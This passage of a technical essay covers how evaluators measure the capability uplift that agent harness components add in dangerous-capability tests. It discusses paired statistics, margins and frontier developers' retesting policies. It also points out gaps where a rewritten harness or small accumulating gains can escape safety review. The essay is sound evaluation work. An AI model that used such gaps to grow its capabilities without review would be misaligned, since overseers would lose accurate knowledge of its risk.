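| Without compiler feedback | 22.1% | 34.5% |
| With compiler feedback | 60.0% | 61.2% |

Search added about 12 points without compiler feedback and about 1 point with it, an interaction of −11. The compiler's error messages supplied much of what the agent would have looked up. An evaluator who tested search only in the full system would have found that it barely helped, although it could help someone without the compiler a lot.

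The uplift from a component can also depend on the model. In a test harness built by Wang and colleagues, removing the planning component lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks from 18% to about zero. Removing it made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored about 44% with or without it.

Interactions take more data to measure than main effects. With the same number of independent runs in all four arms and similar success rates, the standard error of the interaction γ is twice that of a main effect. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) switches two feedback channels of a learning agent on and off, one for facts and one for skills. The agent succeeded 358 times out of 600 with neither channel, 362 with facts only, 343 with skills only and 379 with both. The interaction is 5.3 percentage points. If the runs were independent,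 its standard error would be about 4 points, so chance could easily explain it.

### What four tasks can show

In *SkillBuffBench* (2026), Dong, Wei and colleagues describe a factorial experiment on skills, but they haven't published any results yet. The agent gets no skill, a skill that a person chose for the task, or a library of skills from which it must choose. Each condition runs with memory off and on, in four harnesses and with 11 models. Each combination runs three times on each of four tasks, two in materials science and two in biology, for a total of 3,168 runs.

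Memory is one of the factors because it can substitute for a skill. An agent that remembers how it solved a task may not need written instructions, and if the second run can read notes from the first, the two runs are no longer independent. Dong and colleagues also give every harness equivalent tools for each task. Otherwise, skills could appear to add less to a harness simply because its better built-in tools made them less necessary.

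Once the results are in, this design could show whether a skill's effect on a particular task changes with the harness, the model or memory. If a skill clearly helped in one setup and hurt in another, even on a single task, it would not have a single uplift, but showing this would take more than three repeats. The three skill conditions can also separate how useful a skill is from how hard it is for the agent to find.

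Four tasks can't give a reliable average for scientific work, however many times each is run. Dong and colleagues plan to estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a set of four tasks at random from the original four, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain. Suppose a skill adds 40 points on one task and nothing on the others. The average gain is 10 points, but about 32% of the sets will leave out the task that improved and show no gain, so the 95% interval will include zero.

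False positives are also likely. If a useless skill is equally likely to raise or lower each task's score, all four scores will rise by chance one time in 16. Every draw then shows a gain, so the interval excludes zero. This would happen in about three of the 44 pairs of model and harness on average. None of the four tasks tests a dangerous capability, so the study can serve as a template for a safety evaluation but not replace one.

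### Choosing which combinations to test

A full factorial design soon requires too many runs. Ten components have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, even before the evaluator varies the model or harness. A sensible first test compares an agent that has all the components with one that has none. If the gain is large, the evaluator should find out where it comes from. A small gain is only partly reassuring, because one component may hide another's effect, for example by filling the context with irrelevant text.

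The pairs most worth testing are those where

- one component's output is something the other needs, such as a list of software flaws and a tool that tests them
- the components help with different steps of the same threat scenario
- one component fixes the problem that stops the agent in failed runs with the other
- one component changes how the agent finds or remembers the others.

The last kind of pair is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues hid an agent's tools behind a search function, so the agent had to find each tool and then call it through a separate command. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found tools but tried to call them directly, and the harness rejected these calls in 95 of 96 runs on one set of tasks. A new component for finding tools could similarly change the uplift of every other component in the library.

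If no pairs stand out, the evaluator can give each run a random half of the components. For any pair, about a quarter of the runs will then have both components, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second, and a quarter neither, so the same runs provide data on all 45 pairs. The evaluator should then confirm the largest interactions in new four-arm experiments. This method can miss an effect that requires three or more particular components, which is another reason to test the full set.

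### Small gains that add up

A developer may add components one at a time, approving each if it raises the success rate on a dangerous-capability suite by less than 5 points. If ten components each add 2 points, all of them pass, and the agent ends up 20 points better:

| Version tested | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 pp | +2 pp |
| 3 | +2 pp | +6 pp |
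| 5 | +2 pp | +10 pp |
| 10 | +2 pp | +20 pp |

Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing each version with a fixed reference agent as well as with its predecessor. In this example, the gain over the reference passes 5 points at version 3. The comparison with the previous version is still useful because it shows which change caused a jump.

The larger difference is also easier to detect. Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks give about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between harnesses. With that many tasks, most 2-point gains would go unnoticed, but a 20-point gain would be obvious.

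The last agent that went through a full dangerous-capability evaluation is a good reference, because its absolute level of risk is known. The evaluator should save that agent's exact model version, harness, components and settings, and run it again alongside each new version instead of reusing its old scores. If the provider plans to retire the model, the evaluator should run the old reference and its replacement on the same tasks while both are available. The evaluator should not move the reference forward after every approval, because the newly approved agent may not have had a full evaluation.

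Gains from successive changes to an agent don't always accumulate. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant improvement with a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled. Components that can substitute for each other may add less together than the sum of their separate gains, while those that together complete a sequence of necessary steps may add far more. Only a test of the whole agent can show their combined effect.

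### When the model changes

Upgrading the model can make an old uplift figure useless, for much the same reason that two components can interact. Suppose a component raises the agent's success rate on the first half of a task from 10% to 90%, but the old model completes the second half only 5% of the time. The overall success rate rises from 0.5% to 4.5%, an uplift of 4 points. A new model completes the first half 20% of the time without the component and the second half 60% of the time. If the component still raises the first-half rate to 90%, the overall rate rises from 12% to 54%, an uplift of 42 points. The same component adds more because the new model is more likely to complete the second half.

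Uplift can also shrink. If the new model completed the first half 85% of the time without help, the same component would add only 3 points. The new model may also work badly with a component that suited the old one. Liu and Han cite evidence that models trained on the records of one harness can lose up to 29 points in another.

In their data, the ranking of the harnesses may have reversed between two versions of a model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenCode solved 19 of the 45 hard repairs, fewer than either of the other two harnesses. With its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs, more than either of the others. The first result rests on a difference of only a few tasks, and on the larger set the three harnesses scored about the same with the new model. Still, it would have been unsafe to assume that the old ranking applied to the new version.

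Testing a component with a stronger model than the one in use gives early warning that its uplift may change after an upgrade. A developer can use an unreleased successor, while an outside evaluator may have to use another company's best model. A successor from the same family is the better choice, because another company's model may work poorly with the harness and hide the effect. Both arms must use the same model. If the uplift rises from 2 points with the current model to 25 with the stronger one, the evaluator knows before the upgrade that the component needs attention.

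But a stronger model doesn't always gain more. Of the three Claude models, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between harnesses on Starace's harder questions and the smallest on the easier ones. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long texts, the best harness added 38.5 points for Qwen3.8-27B and only 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol started at 60% and had room to gain much more. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests ten models in seven harnesses, finds that the relation between a model's strength and its sensitivity to the harness depends on how strict the pass mark is.

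A component that adds little to the strongest model could still bring a freely available one close to it, so evaluators should also test a weaker model, particularly one whose weights anyone can download. In *LongHarness Bench*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 9.5% without a harness and 42.5% in its best one, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.5% in OpenCode.

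## Telling a real difference from noise, and a safe result from a weak test

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once per arm on 60 tasks and gets these results:

| | Solved with the component | Failed with the component |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without it | 18 | 3 |
| Failed without it | 9 | 30 |

The success rate rises from 35% (21 tasks) to 45% (27 tasks), an uplift of 10 percentage points. The whole difference comes from the 12 discordant tasks, those with different results in the two arms. Cho and Park call the nine solved only in the component arm "helpful flips" and the other three "harmful flips". Even a component with no effect would produce flips in both directions, so the evaluator needs to know how easily chance could produce a 9–3 split.

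### The error bar on a paired difference

Score each task +1 if only the component arm solved it, −1 if only the baseline arm did, and 0 if both arms got the same result. With b helpful flips and c harmful flips on n tasks, the average score is (b − c)/n, which is the uplift. The squared scores average (b + c)/n, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth:

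SE = √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(12 − 0.6) / 60 = 5.6 pp.

An evaluator who had only the two success rates would get a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/60 + 0.45 × 0.55/60) = 8.9 pp. Pairing gives a smaller standard error because the same tasks tend to be hard for both arms, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Without pairing, the evaluator would need two and a half times as many tasks to get the same precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from Anthropic to statistics for language-model tests, calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends paired analysis wherever practicable.

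A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so here it runs from −1 to +21 points. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true uplift.

McNemar's test uses only the 12 flips. If the component does nothing, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 12 tosses split at least as unevenly as 9–3, in either direction, is

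p = 2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.15.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this one isn't.

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which describes averages well only when they cover many tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals built with 1.96 on simulated data. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals for a single success rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for single success rates, and a Bayesian method for paired results.

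However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested methods for paired results in simulations with 15 to 100 items, and found a simpler one, by Bonett and Price, more reliable in the worst cases. It adds one imaginary flip in each direction before computing the interval, which gives −2 to +21 points in the example. Arawjo also prefers the mid-p variant of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives a p-value of 0.09 here. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow on paired pass-or-fail results even with 100 items, and Arawjo advises against them for smaller samples.

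All these methods assume the scores are correct. Arawjo found that grading by a language model can produce false positives even when the model's agreement with human graders is "almost perfect". The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the results and use their grades to correct the estimate.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no uplift"

With a p-value of 0.15, the split could plausibly have come from chance alone or from a large real effect. The interval reaches +21 points, so the data are compatible with the component raising the share of tasks the agent solves from 35% to more than half.

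Such a small test was unlikely to settle the question. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If a component truly adds 10 points and the result changes on 20% of the tasks, a test on 60 tasks has less than an even chance of finding a significant difference. The true uplift would have to be about 15 points for the test to have 80% power. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, classifies non-significant results as inconclusive. By that standard, METR's 8-point gain from harness work is inconclusive, and so is the lack of a difference between kinds of feedback on the 55 repairs that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used.

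A poorly chosen label can hide this uncertainty. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tests each skill on ten requirements and checks whether the ten differences favour one direction more consistently than chance would. It labels a skill "Golden" if the skill helps significantly, "Harmful" if it hurts significantly, and "Ineffective" otherwise. Suppose each requirement is either passed or failed, and a skill turns five failures into passes without causing any new failures. The p-value is 2/32 = 0.06, so the benchmark would label the skill "Ineffective" even though it raised the pass rate by 50 percentage points.

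Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 12 flips, at least ten must go the same way for the exact McNemar test to be significant, which requires a measured uplift of at least 13 points. If the true uplift is 5 points, every significant uplift from such a test will be more than double the true value.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A developer who wants to know whether a component is useful can reasonably assume that it does nothing until there is evidence that it helps. In a safety test, the same assumption can make a component look safe because the test was weak, since the fewer tasks the evaluator runs, the less likely they are to find uplift. The evaluator should instead assume that the component adds a worrying amount of capability and require evidence that it doesn't.

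To show that a component adds little capability, someone has to set a margin, the largest acceptable uplift, before the runs start. The evaluator then checks whether the upper confidence bound lies below the margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a new treatment isn't worse than the old one by more than a set amount. Only the upper bound matters, so the evaluator can use a one-sided 95% bound, which is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. In the example, it is 10 + 1.645 × 5.6 ≈ 19 points. This is above a margin of 5 points, so the test doesn't show that the component's uplift is acceptable.

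Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, provide real examples of both an informative and an uninformative null result. They had three AI skill-writing procedures build libraries of skills from an agent's failures, and then compared the agent with and without each library on the same tasks. These are two of their 18 comparisons, both with GPT-5.4-mini in Codex:

| | Financial documents | Spreadsheets |
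|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 94 | 392 |
| Helpful flips | 17 | 30 |
| Harmful flips | 15 | 27 |
| Uplift | +2.1 pp | +0.8 pp |
| 95% confidence interval | −9.7 to +13.9 pp | −3.0 to +4.5 pp |
| p | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Neither result is close to statistically significant. But the spreadsheet result rules out an uplift of 5 points on that kind of task, while the other result can't rule out an uplift of 13 points.

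Ruling out a small uplift takes many tasks. If the component has no effect and 20% of tasks are discordant, the variance of the per-task scores is 0.20. The number of tasks needed to exclude an uplift of 5 points with one-sided 95% confidence and 80% power is then

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 500,

where 1.645 comes from the confidence level and 0.84 from the power. A discordance rate of 20% is realistic. Across Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons, 877 of 4,374 task pairs were discordant, which is also 20%.

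The required number depends heavily on the margin and on whether the component has a small real effect:

| Margin | Tasks needed if true uplift is 0 | Tasks needed if true uplift is 2 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 120 | 190 |
| 5 pp | 500 | 1,400 |
| 3 pp | 1,400 | 12,300 |

With 60 tasks and a margin of 5 points, a component that does nothing would pass about one time in five, and only when chance made it appear to lower the agent's score. Many dangerous-capability suites are about this size, including Irregular's challenges and the AI Security Institute's narrow cyber suite.

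Miller reaches a similar order of magnitude for the ordinary question of whether two systems differ. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions. Miller uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the systems, but the example's assumptions imply 1/12, which would lower the number to about 730, still far more than most agent suites contain.

High statistical power doesn't help if the experiment can't register the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a difference of zero with a very narrow interval, and its simulations show that the design would almost certainly have detected a large effect on the scores. But the simulations inserted the effect directly into the scores so, as the paper acknowledges, they don't show that a real change in the agent's behaviour would have changed the scores. The known-good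 component described earlier helps test whether it would.

### When the agent never succeeds

On the hardest tasks, the component arm may have no successes at all. The bell-curve formula then gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator were certain that the agent can't do the task. A better bound is the highest success rate p that would still produce 60 failures in a row 5% of the time:

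(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

If an agent fails all n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is roughly 3/n, or 5% for 60 attempts. An agent with a 4.9% success rate would still succeed at least once in 50 attempts 92% of the time, so 60 straight failures are weak reassurance about an attacker who can keep trying. Lowering the bound below 1% takes 299 straight failures, and lowering it below 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

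Uplift can't exceed the component arm's success rate, so 60 failures in 60 attempts also limit uplift to 4.9 points, whatever happened in the baseline arm. That is just within a 5-point margin, and it takes 60 attempts instead of 500. But 5 points may be too generous a margin for tasks like these, where any success could mean the agent can do something it couldn't do before.

The meaning of the 4.9% bound depends on how the evaluator distributed the 60 attempts. If all 60 were at one task, it is a bound on the success rate for that task. If the agent tried each of 60 tasks once, it is a bound on the average success rate, and the agent could still have a 63% success rate on each of three tasks. If the agent tried each of six tasks ten times, the evaluator has seen only six examples of that kind of task. The agent could still solve up to 39% of similar tasks, because even at that rate, six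 tasks drawn at random would all be unsolvable 5% of the time.

### Repeated runs and families of tasks

Running the same 60 tasks three times doesn't produce 180 independent results. Miller separates the variance that comes from the choice of tasks from the variance between runs of the same task. For an uplift measured with K runs per task in each arm,

SE² = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n,

where ω² is the variance of the true uplift from task to task, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average run-to-run variances in the two arms. More runs reduce only the second part. The evaluator should average the runs within each task and then compute the standard error from the n differences between the averages.

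Repeated runs can still help a great deal. If a component changes nothing, its effect doesn't vary across tasks (ω² is zero) and every flip is run-to-run noise, so nine runs per arm on 60 tasks are about as precise as single runs on 500 tasks. But if the component raises success by 30 points on half the tasks and lowers it by 30 on the other half, the standard error can't fall below 0.3/√60 = 3.9 points, however many times each task is run. This limit applies when the evaluator wants to generalize to other tasks of the same kind, as dangerous-capability tests usually must. If only these 60 tasks matter, more runs can keep reducing the error.

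Li and colleagues report that curated skills add 18.9 points on cybersecurity tasks, averaged over 18 configurations with three runs per task. That is 378 runs per arm, but on only seven tasks. The average may be precise for those seven and still be a poor estimate for cybersecurity in general.

Single runs also make it hard to interpret a change in the outcome of an individual task. Tank and Nama count 553 gains and 324 losses, cases in which the agent failed with a library on a task it had solved without skills. The losses are 7.4% of all comparisons. When Liu and Han reran software repairs with nothing changed, a median of 13% of tasks had a different outcome. If about half of those changes were from success to failure, chance alone could produce nearly as many losses as Tank and Nama observed. The difference between gains and losses is better evidence of the libraries' effect than either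 count alone.

Similar tasks cause the same problem as repeated runs. If tasks come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 60 tasks in the example come from 12 practice networks with five tasks each, and the differences between the arms are correlated at 0.3 within each network. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 60 tasks give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The standard error rises from 5.6 to 8.3 points, and the interval widens to between −6 and +26 points.

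The effect can be larger in practice. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the families tripled the standard error. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from templates that each produce many variants of a question. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike than variants from the same template, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

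An evaluator with very few families can't correct for this using the test data alone. When Qiu resampled whole repositories, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results on similar tasks. This worked well for single-attempt scores but not for pass@16, where the intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time on the ten-template sets.

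Qiu measured the scores of single systems, whereas a comparison between arms needs a ρ estimated from the paired score differences. Pairing removes the correlation that comes from shared difficulty, but the differences can still be correlated because a component may help with every task on a particular network.

### Sharing information between small suites

With several small suites, the evaluator could analyse each one separately and get wide intervals, or combine them and lose sight of how they differ. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It treats the success rates of individual tasks or suites as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the data, and it pulls each estimate towards the group average. In a simple version,

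estimate = (s × m + successes) / (s + attempts),

where m is the group average and s is the number of attempts that the average counts for. With m = 45% and s = 2, a task with no successes in three attempts gets an estimate of 18%, and one with three successes gets 78%. The more attempts a task has, the less the group average matters.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) suggests hierarchical models for benchmarks in which some tasks have far fewer items than others. Luettgau and colleagues recommend them for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. These models can estimate the probability that a result exceeds a safety threshold. This helps because, with a threshold of 25%, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% are practically the same evidence and shouldn't lead to opposite decisions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters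 for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on an agent benchmark. Its hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of tasks.

Safety experiments with people have also used the method. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial, used it to combine results from five tasks while allowing for differences in the participants' skill.

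When evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, pulling estimates towards the average can hide the exception they are looking for. Suppose the average success rate in a suite is 2%, s is 10, and the agent solves one task in all five attempts. The model's estimate for that task is (0.2 + 5)/15 = 35%, although the agent has never failed it. Evaluators should therefore report the raw counts for each task alongside the model's estimates. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of several distributions instead of one, which might let the model treat a few solvable tasks as a separate group.

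### Many suites, many looks and many components

If an evaluator tests a useless component on 18 independent suites and uses p < 0.05 each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Five of Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons were significant at 0.05, but only three met the corrected threshold of 0.0028. All three came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on spreadsheet tasks. Bonferroni's correction can be too strict when the comparisons share tasks, and Arawjo recommends methods that account for this overlap.

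These corrections are dangerous if the evaluator treats "no significant uplift" as a pass. Testing more suites makes the threshold for significance stricter, which would make passing easier and weaken the safeguard.

The margin test avoids this problem if the component must pass on every suite. A component that exceeds the margin on any suite has at most a 5% chance of passing that suite, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all, so the evaluator doesn't need a correction to limit false passes. But harmless components will fail more often. With ten independent suites and 80% power on each, a component that has no effect passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 98% power on each suite, or about 1,100 tasks per suite instead of 500 under the earlier assumptions.

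Checking the results repeatedly also increases the chance of error. Suppose the evaluator checks after every 100 tasks and stops as soon as the upper bound falls below the margin. With five checks, the chance of clearing a component whose true uplift equals the margin rises from 5% to about 13%. One solution is to allow only a 1% chance of error at each check. This raises the maximum number of tasks from 500 to about 800, though some harmless components will pass earlier.

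*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding runs until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This is safer than stopping at a favourable result, because the width depends much less on which arm is ahead. But the paper also advises declaring a difference only when the two systems' separate intervals don't overlap, which would be a poor rule for detecting dangerous uplift. The rule ignores the pairing, and in the 60-task example the arms would have to differ by about 25 points to satisfy it.

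Errors also build up as new components arrive. If 40 components each add exactly the margin and the evaluator allows a 5% error on each test, two will pass on average. To keep the total risk of a wrong clearance below 5% however many components arrive, the evaluator can allow the i-th one an error of

α_i = 0.05 × 6 / (π² × i²),

because these amounts add up to 5%. Later tests then cost more. With a 5-point margin and the same assumptions as before, the first component needs about 590 tasks and the tenth about 1,460. It may be cheaper to test components in batches against the fixed reference agent and examine them individually only if the batch fails. All these calculations assume that nobody has revised a component in response to earlier scores on the same tasks.

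## Deciding what to do with the result

Once an evaluator has estimated what a component adds, someone has to decide whether to accept it, restrict its use or hold it back. That decision depends on how much capability is too much, which no measurement can settle. The limit can apply either to the gain or to what the agent can do once it has the component.

### Limits on the change and limits on the level

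A change limit caps the uplift. For example, a developer might accept a component only if it adds less than 10 percentage points on a dangerous-capability suite. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists a similar comparison, of new models with previously evaluated ones, among the common types of assessment. A level limit caps the success rate of the agent with the component, whatever the rate was before. In practice, the evaluator should compare the upper confidence bound with the limit, as in a non-inferiority test. For simplicity, the figures below are treated as exact, with a change limit of 10 points and a level limit of 50%.

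| Component | Baseline arm | Component arm | Change limit | Level limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 14% | Pass | Pass |
| B | 46% | 53% | Pass | Fail |
| C | 8% | 41% | Fail | Pass |
| D | 72% | 73% | Pass | Fail |

Component A is easy to accept. If the developer's only rule were a change limit, they would also accept B, even though B takes the agent past the level at which it needs stronger safeguards. A series of small gains can also take the agent past that level.

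With only a level limit, the developer would accept C, even though it makes the agent five times as successful. The existing safeguards suit an agent that succeeds 8% of the time, and another component like C could raise the success rate well past 50%. A level limit would also block D, which adds almost nothing, while the same agent stays in use without D and succeeds 72% of the time. In that case the developer should restrict the agent, since removing D would achieve very little.

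Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines both kinds of limit. Its level limits are called Critical Capability Levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. Each has a lower alert threshold, which should give a warning before the model can reach the critical level between two full assessments. Suppose the critical level is a 60% success rate and the agent gains at most 3 points a month. Then

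alert threshold = 60 − 3 × (months between full tests),

which is 51% with a test every three months and 42% with one every six. The monthly figure has to include gains from the harness as well as from training, and it is hard to predict. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped a fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science wasn't mature enough to predict how large it should be.

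A developer can also measure the change against what others already have. Google DeepMind counts it in a model's favour if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve. Extra caution makes sense for generated components, because the common baseline rises each time a developer publishes one on the grounds that it adds little to what others have published.

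Besides accepting a component or holding it back, the developer can remove a credential, confine the component to a sandbox, offer it only to vetted users, or use it internally without publishing it. The choice should depend partly on how easily the developer can undo it. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. That holds for a skill on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall a skill that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer should therefore set stricter limits for publication than for internal use, except perhaps for components that speed up AI research, where internal use may be the main risk.

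### Expressing the gain as training compute

Ten points on one suite may be a much bigger advance than ten points on another, so a developer may want a common unit. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a model's training compute (the amount of computation used to train it) would have to increase for the model to do as well without the enhancement as the original does with it.

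Suppose a family of models scores 20 + 20 × log₁₀(c) percent on a suite, where c is training compute relative to the smallest model. The smallest model scores 20%, and a component raises that to 34%. Setting the two equal gives

20 + 20 × log₁₀(c) = 34, so c = 10^0.7 ≈ 5.

The component adds as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, which makes this harness change comparable with a new model. Under a rule that Anthropic adopted in 2024 and has since replaced, a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts more efficient training methods, called for a comprehensive assessment. The component would exceed that threshold, while some new models would not.

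The factor is too unstable to serve as a limit, though. On a suite where ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the same 14-point gain would convert to a factor of 10^2.8, or about 630. Converting the gain to a factor also magnifies sampling error. If the true gain could be from 10 to 18 points, the factor in the first example could be from 3.2 to 7.9.

The evaluator also needs models that differ only in training compute, which few evaluators have. METR made a rougher comparison in its 2024 study, finding that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the score by about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. But METR had developed its harness techniques mostly on GPT-4. If it had put equal effort into GPT-3.5 Turbo, that model might have scored higher. The gap between the two models would then be smaller, and the gain from further training would be larger than that gap.

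Compute-equivalent gain gives a rough sense of how much a component adds, but limits should still be expressed as success rates on specific tasks. Some gains have no equivalent in compute, since no amount of training gives a model a login token. An evaluator also cannot multiply the factors of several components to get their combined gain, because components interact.

### When current policies call for new tests

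Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that the big developers' policies leave a gap because they don't require anyone to review a harness that is rewritten between tests. Developers already test their models in strong harnesses, but they retest mostly in response to training events. The argument is based on the policies' wording, and the researchers didn't test whether such a rewrite has ever mattered.

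Their account of Anthropic's policy is out of date. They cite a trigger of four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, which comes from the October 2024 version. That last term often covers tools and scaffolding, so even the old rule may not have depended on training alone. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, plus internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

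The schedule for Risk Reports only partly closes this gap. A more capable or riskier model triggers the separate analyses, but it isn't clear whether an old model in a new harness counts. Each Risk Report has to include evidence from evaluations, but Anthropic doesn't commit to rerunning them in its latest harness. A report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic rewrote a harness just after the date a report describes, about seven months could pass before the next report covered the change.

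The argument fits Google DeepMind better. The company normally runs a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model. After later post-training runs, it checks whether the model has improved materially since the last fully assessed version, using evidence such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It considers another full assessment only if a material improvement could undermine the case for the model's safety. A new harness around an unchanged model doesn't start this process.

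Google DeepMind has other ways to notice a better harness, however. When it tests a model, it tries to anticipate the systems that people will build with it. It may also test more often when progress is fast, and it monitors models after release. To judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, it may also look at its own rate of progress, which would reflect better harnesses. It expects such acceleration to come from models integrated with workflows rather than from a model alone.

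OpenAI has something closer to a harness trigger. In the passage Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote, the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers "any agentic system" that represents a substantial increase in the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI uses. A major new harness could qualify without retraining the model, but OpenAI has to judge what counts as substantial.

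So the criticism is largely right about what triggers a new test. It overstates the problem by implying that a new harness goes entirely unexamined, since scheduled reports and monitoring may still detect it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that auditors track whether the harness is expanding itself. They acknowledge that this would produce false alarms, because a harness can grow without producing sustained gains.

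### Testing every component or the whole agent

One way to close the gap is to test every generated component before the agent may use it. The developer then learns which component caused a gain before anyone can misuse that component. This matters most for components the developer intends to publish.

It is also very expensive. A comparison in the style of SkillsBench takes

87 tasks × 2 arms × 3 runs = 522 runs

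for each configuration of model and harness. At the token use that Li and colleagues recorded for Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands, that comes to about 1.5 billion tokens. An agent that writes 40 components a month would need 20,880 runs a month, and that is for a single configuration. Even then, the test would often fail harmless components. If 20% of task pairs flip by chance and the margin is 5 points, a component that does nothing would pass only about 56% of the time. Testing components one at a time also misses what they do together. For a system like Turbo Harness, which writes a new patch for each task, the approach is hardly possible at all.

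The alternative is to test the whole agent at intervals, with strong elicitation, and leave a safety margin for what may change before the next test. METR proposes such a margin in its example protocol. The margin should cover improvements by the developer and by outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights. Testing the whole agent captures the effects of combining components, and longer intervals leave time to test properly.

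Anthropic's experience supports the last point. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Even so, some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

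The weakness of periodic testing is that nobody knows how large the margin should be. A 10-point margin would have covered the gain from METR's own harness work, but not the much larger harness effects in Starace's tests or Project Naptime. If a gain that large came the day after a full test, users could have the stronger agent for months before anyone tested it.

The choice between testing every component and testing periodically depends mostly on how often a harness gains more than the margin between two full tests. Testing every component wastes money if such gains almost never happen, but periodic tests come too late if they are common. Published experiments show many gains close to zero and a few very large ones, so a cheap, frequent check for large jumps seems better than relying on either approach alone.

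### A staged test

| Stage | What the evaluator tests | When |
|---|---|---|
| Access inventory | Each component's permissions, credentials and destinations | Before first use |
| Screening set | The whole agent with all its new components | Every week |
| Full suite | The whole agent, with a search for latent uplift | On a warning sign, and at least every six months |

Software can do most of the first stage by comparing the access inventory before and after installation. For the second stage, the evaluator might run 30 tasks three times each with both the current agent and the last agent that went through the full suite, for a total of 180 runs. The evaluator should instruct the agent to use the new components.

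Any of these should lead to a full test:

- a gain of 5 points or more on the screening set
- a confirmed success on a task that the older agent has never completed
- a new credential, permission or outside connection that could serve a step in a threat scenario
- a new model in the same harness

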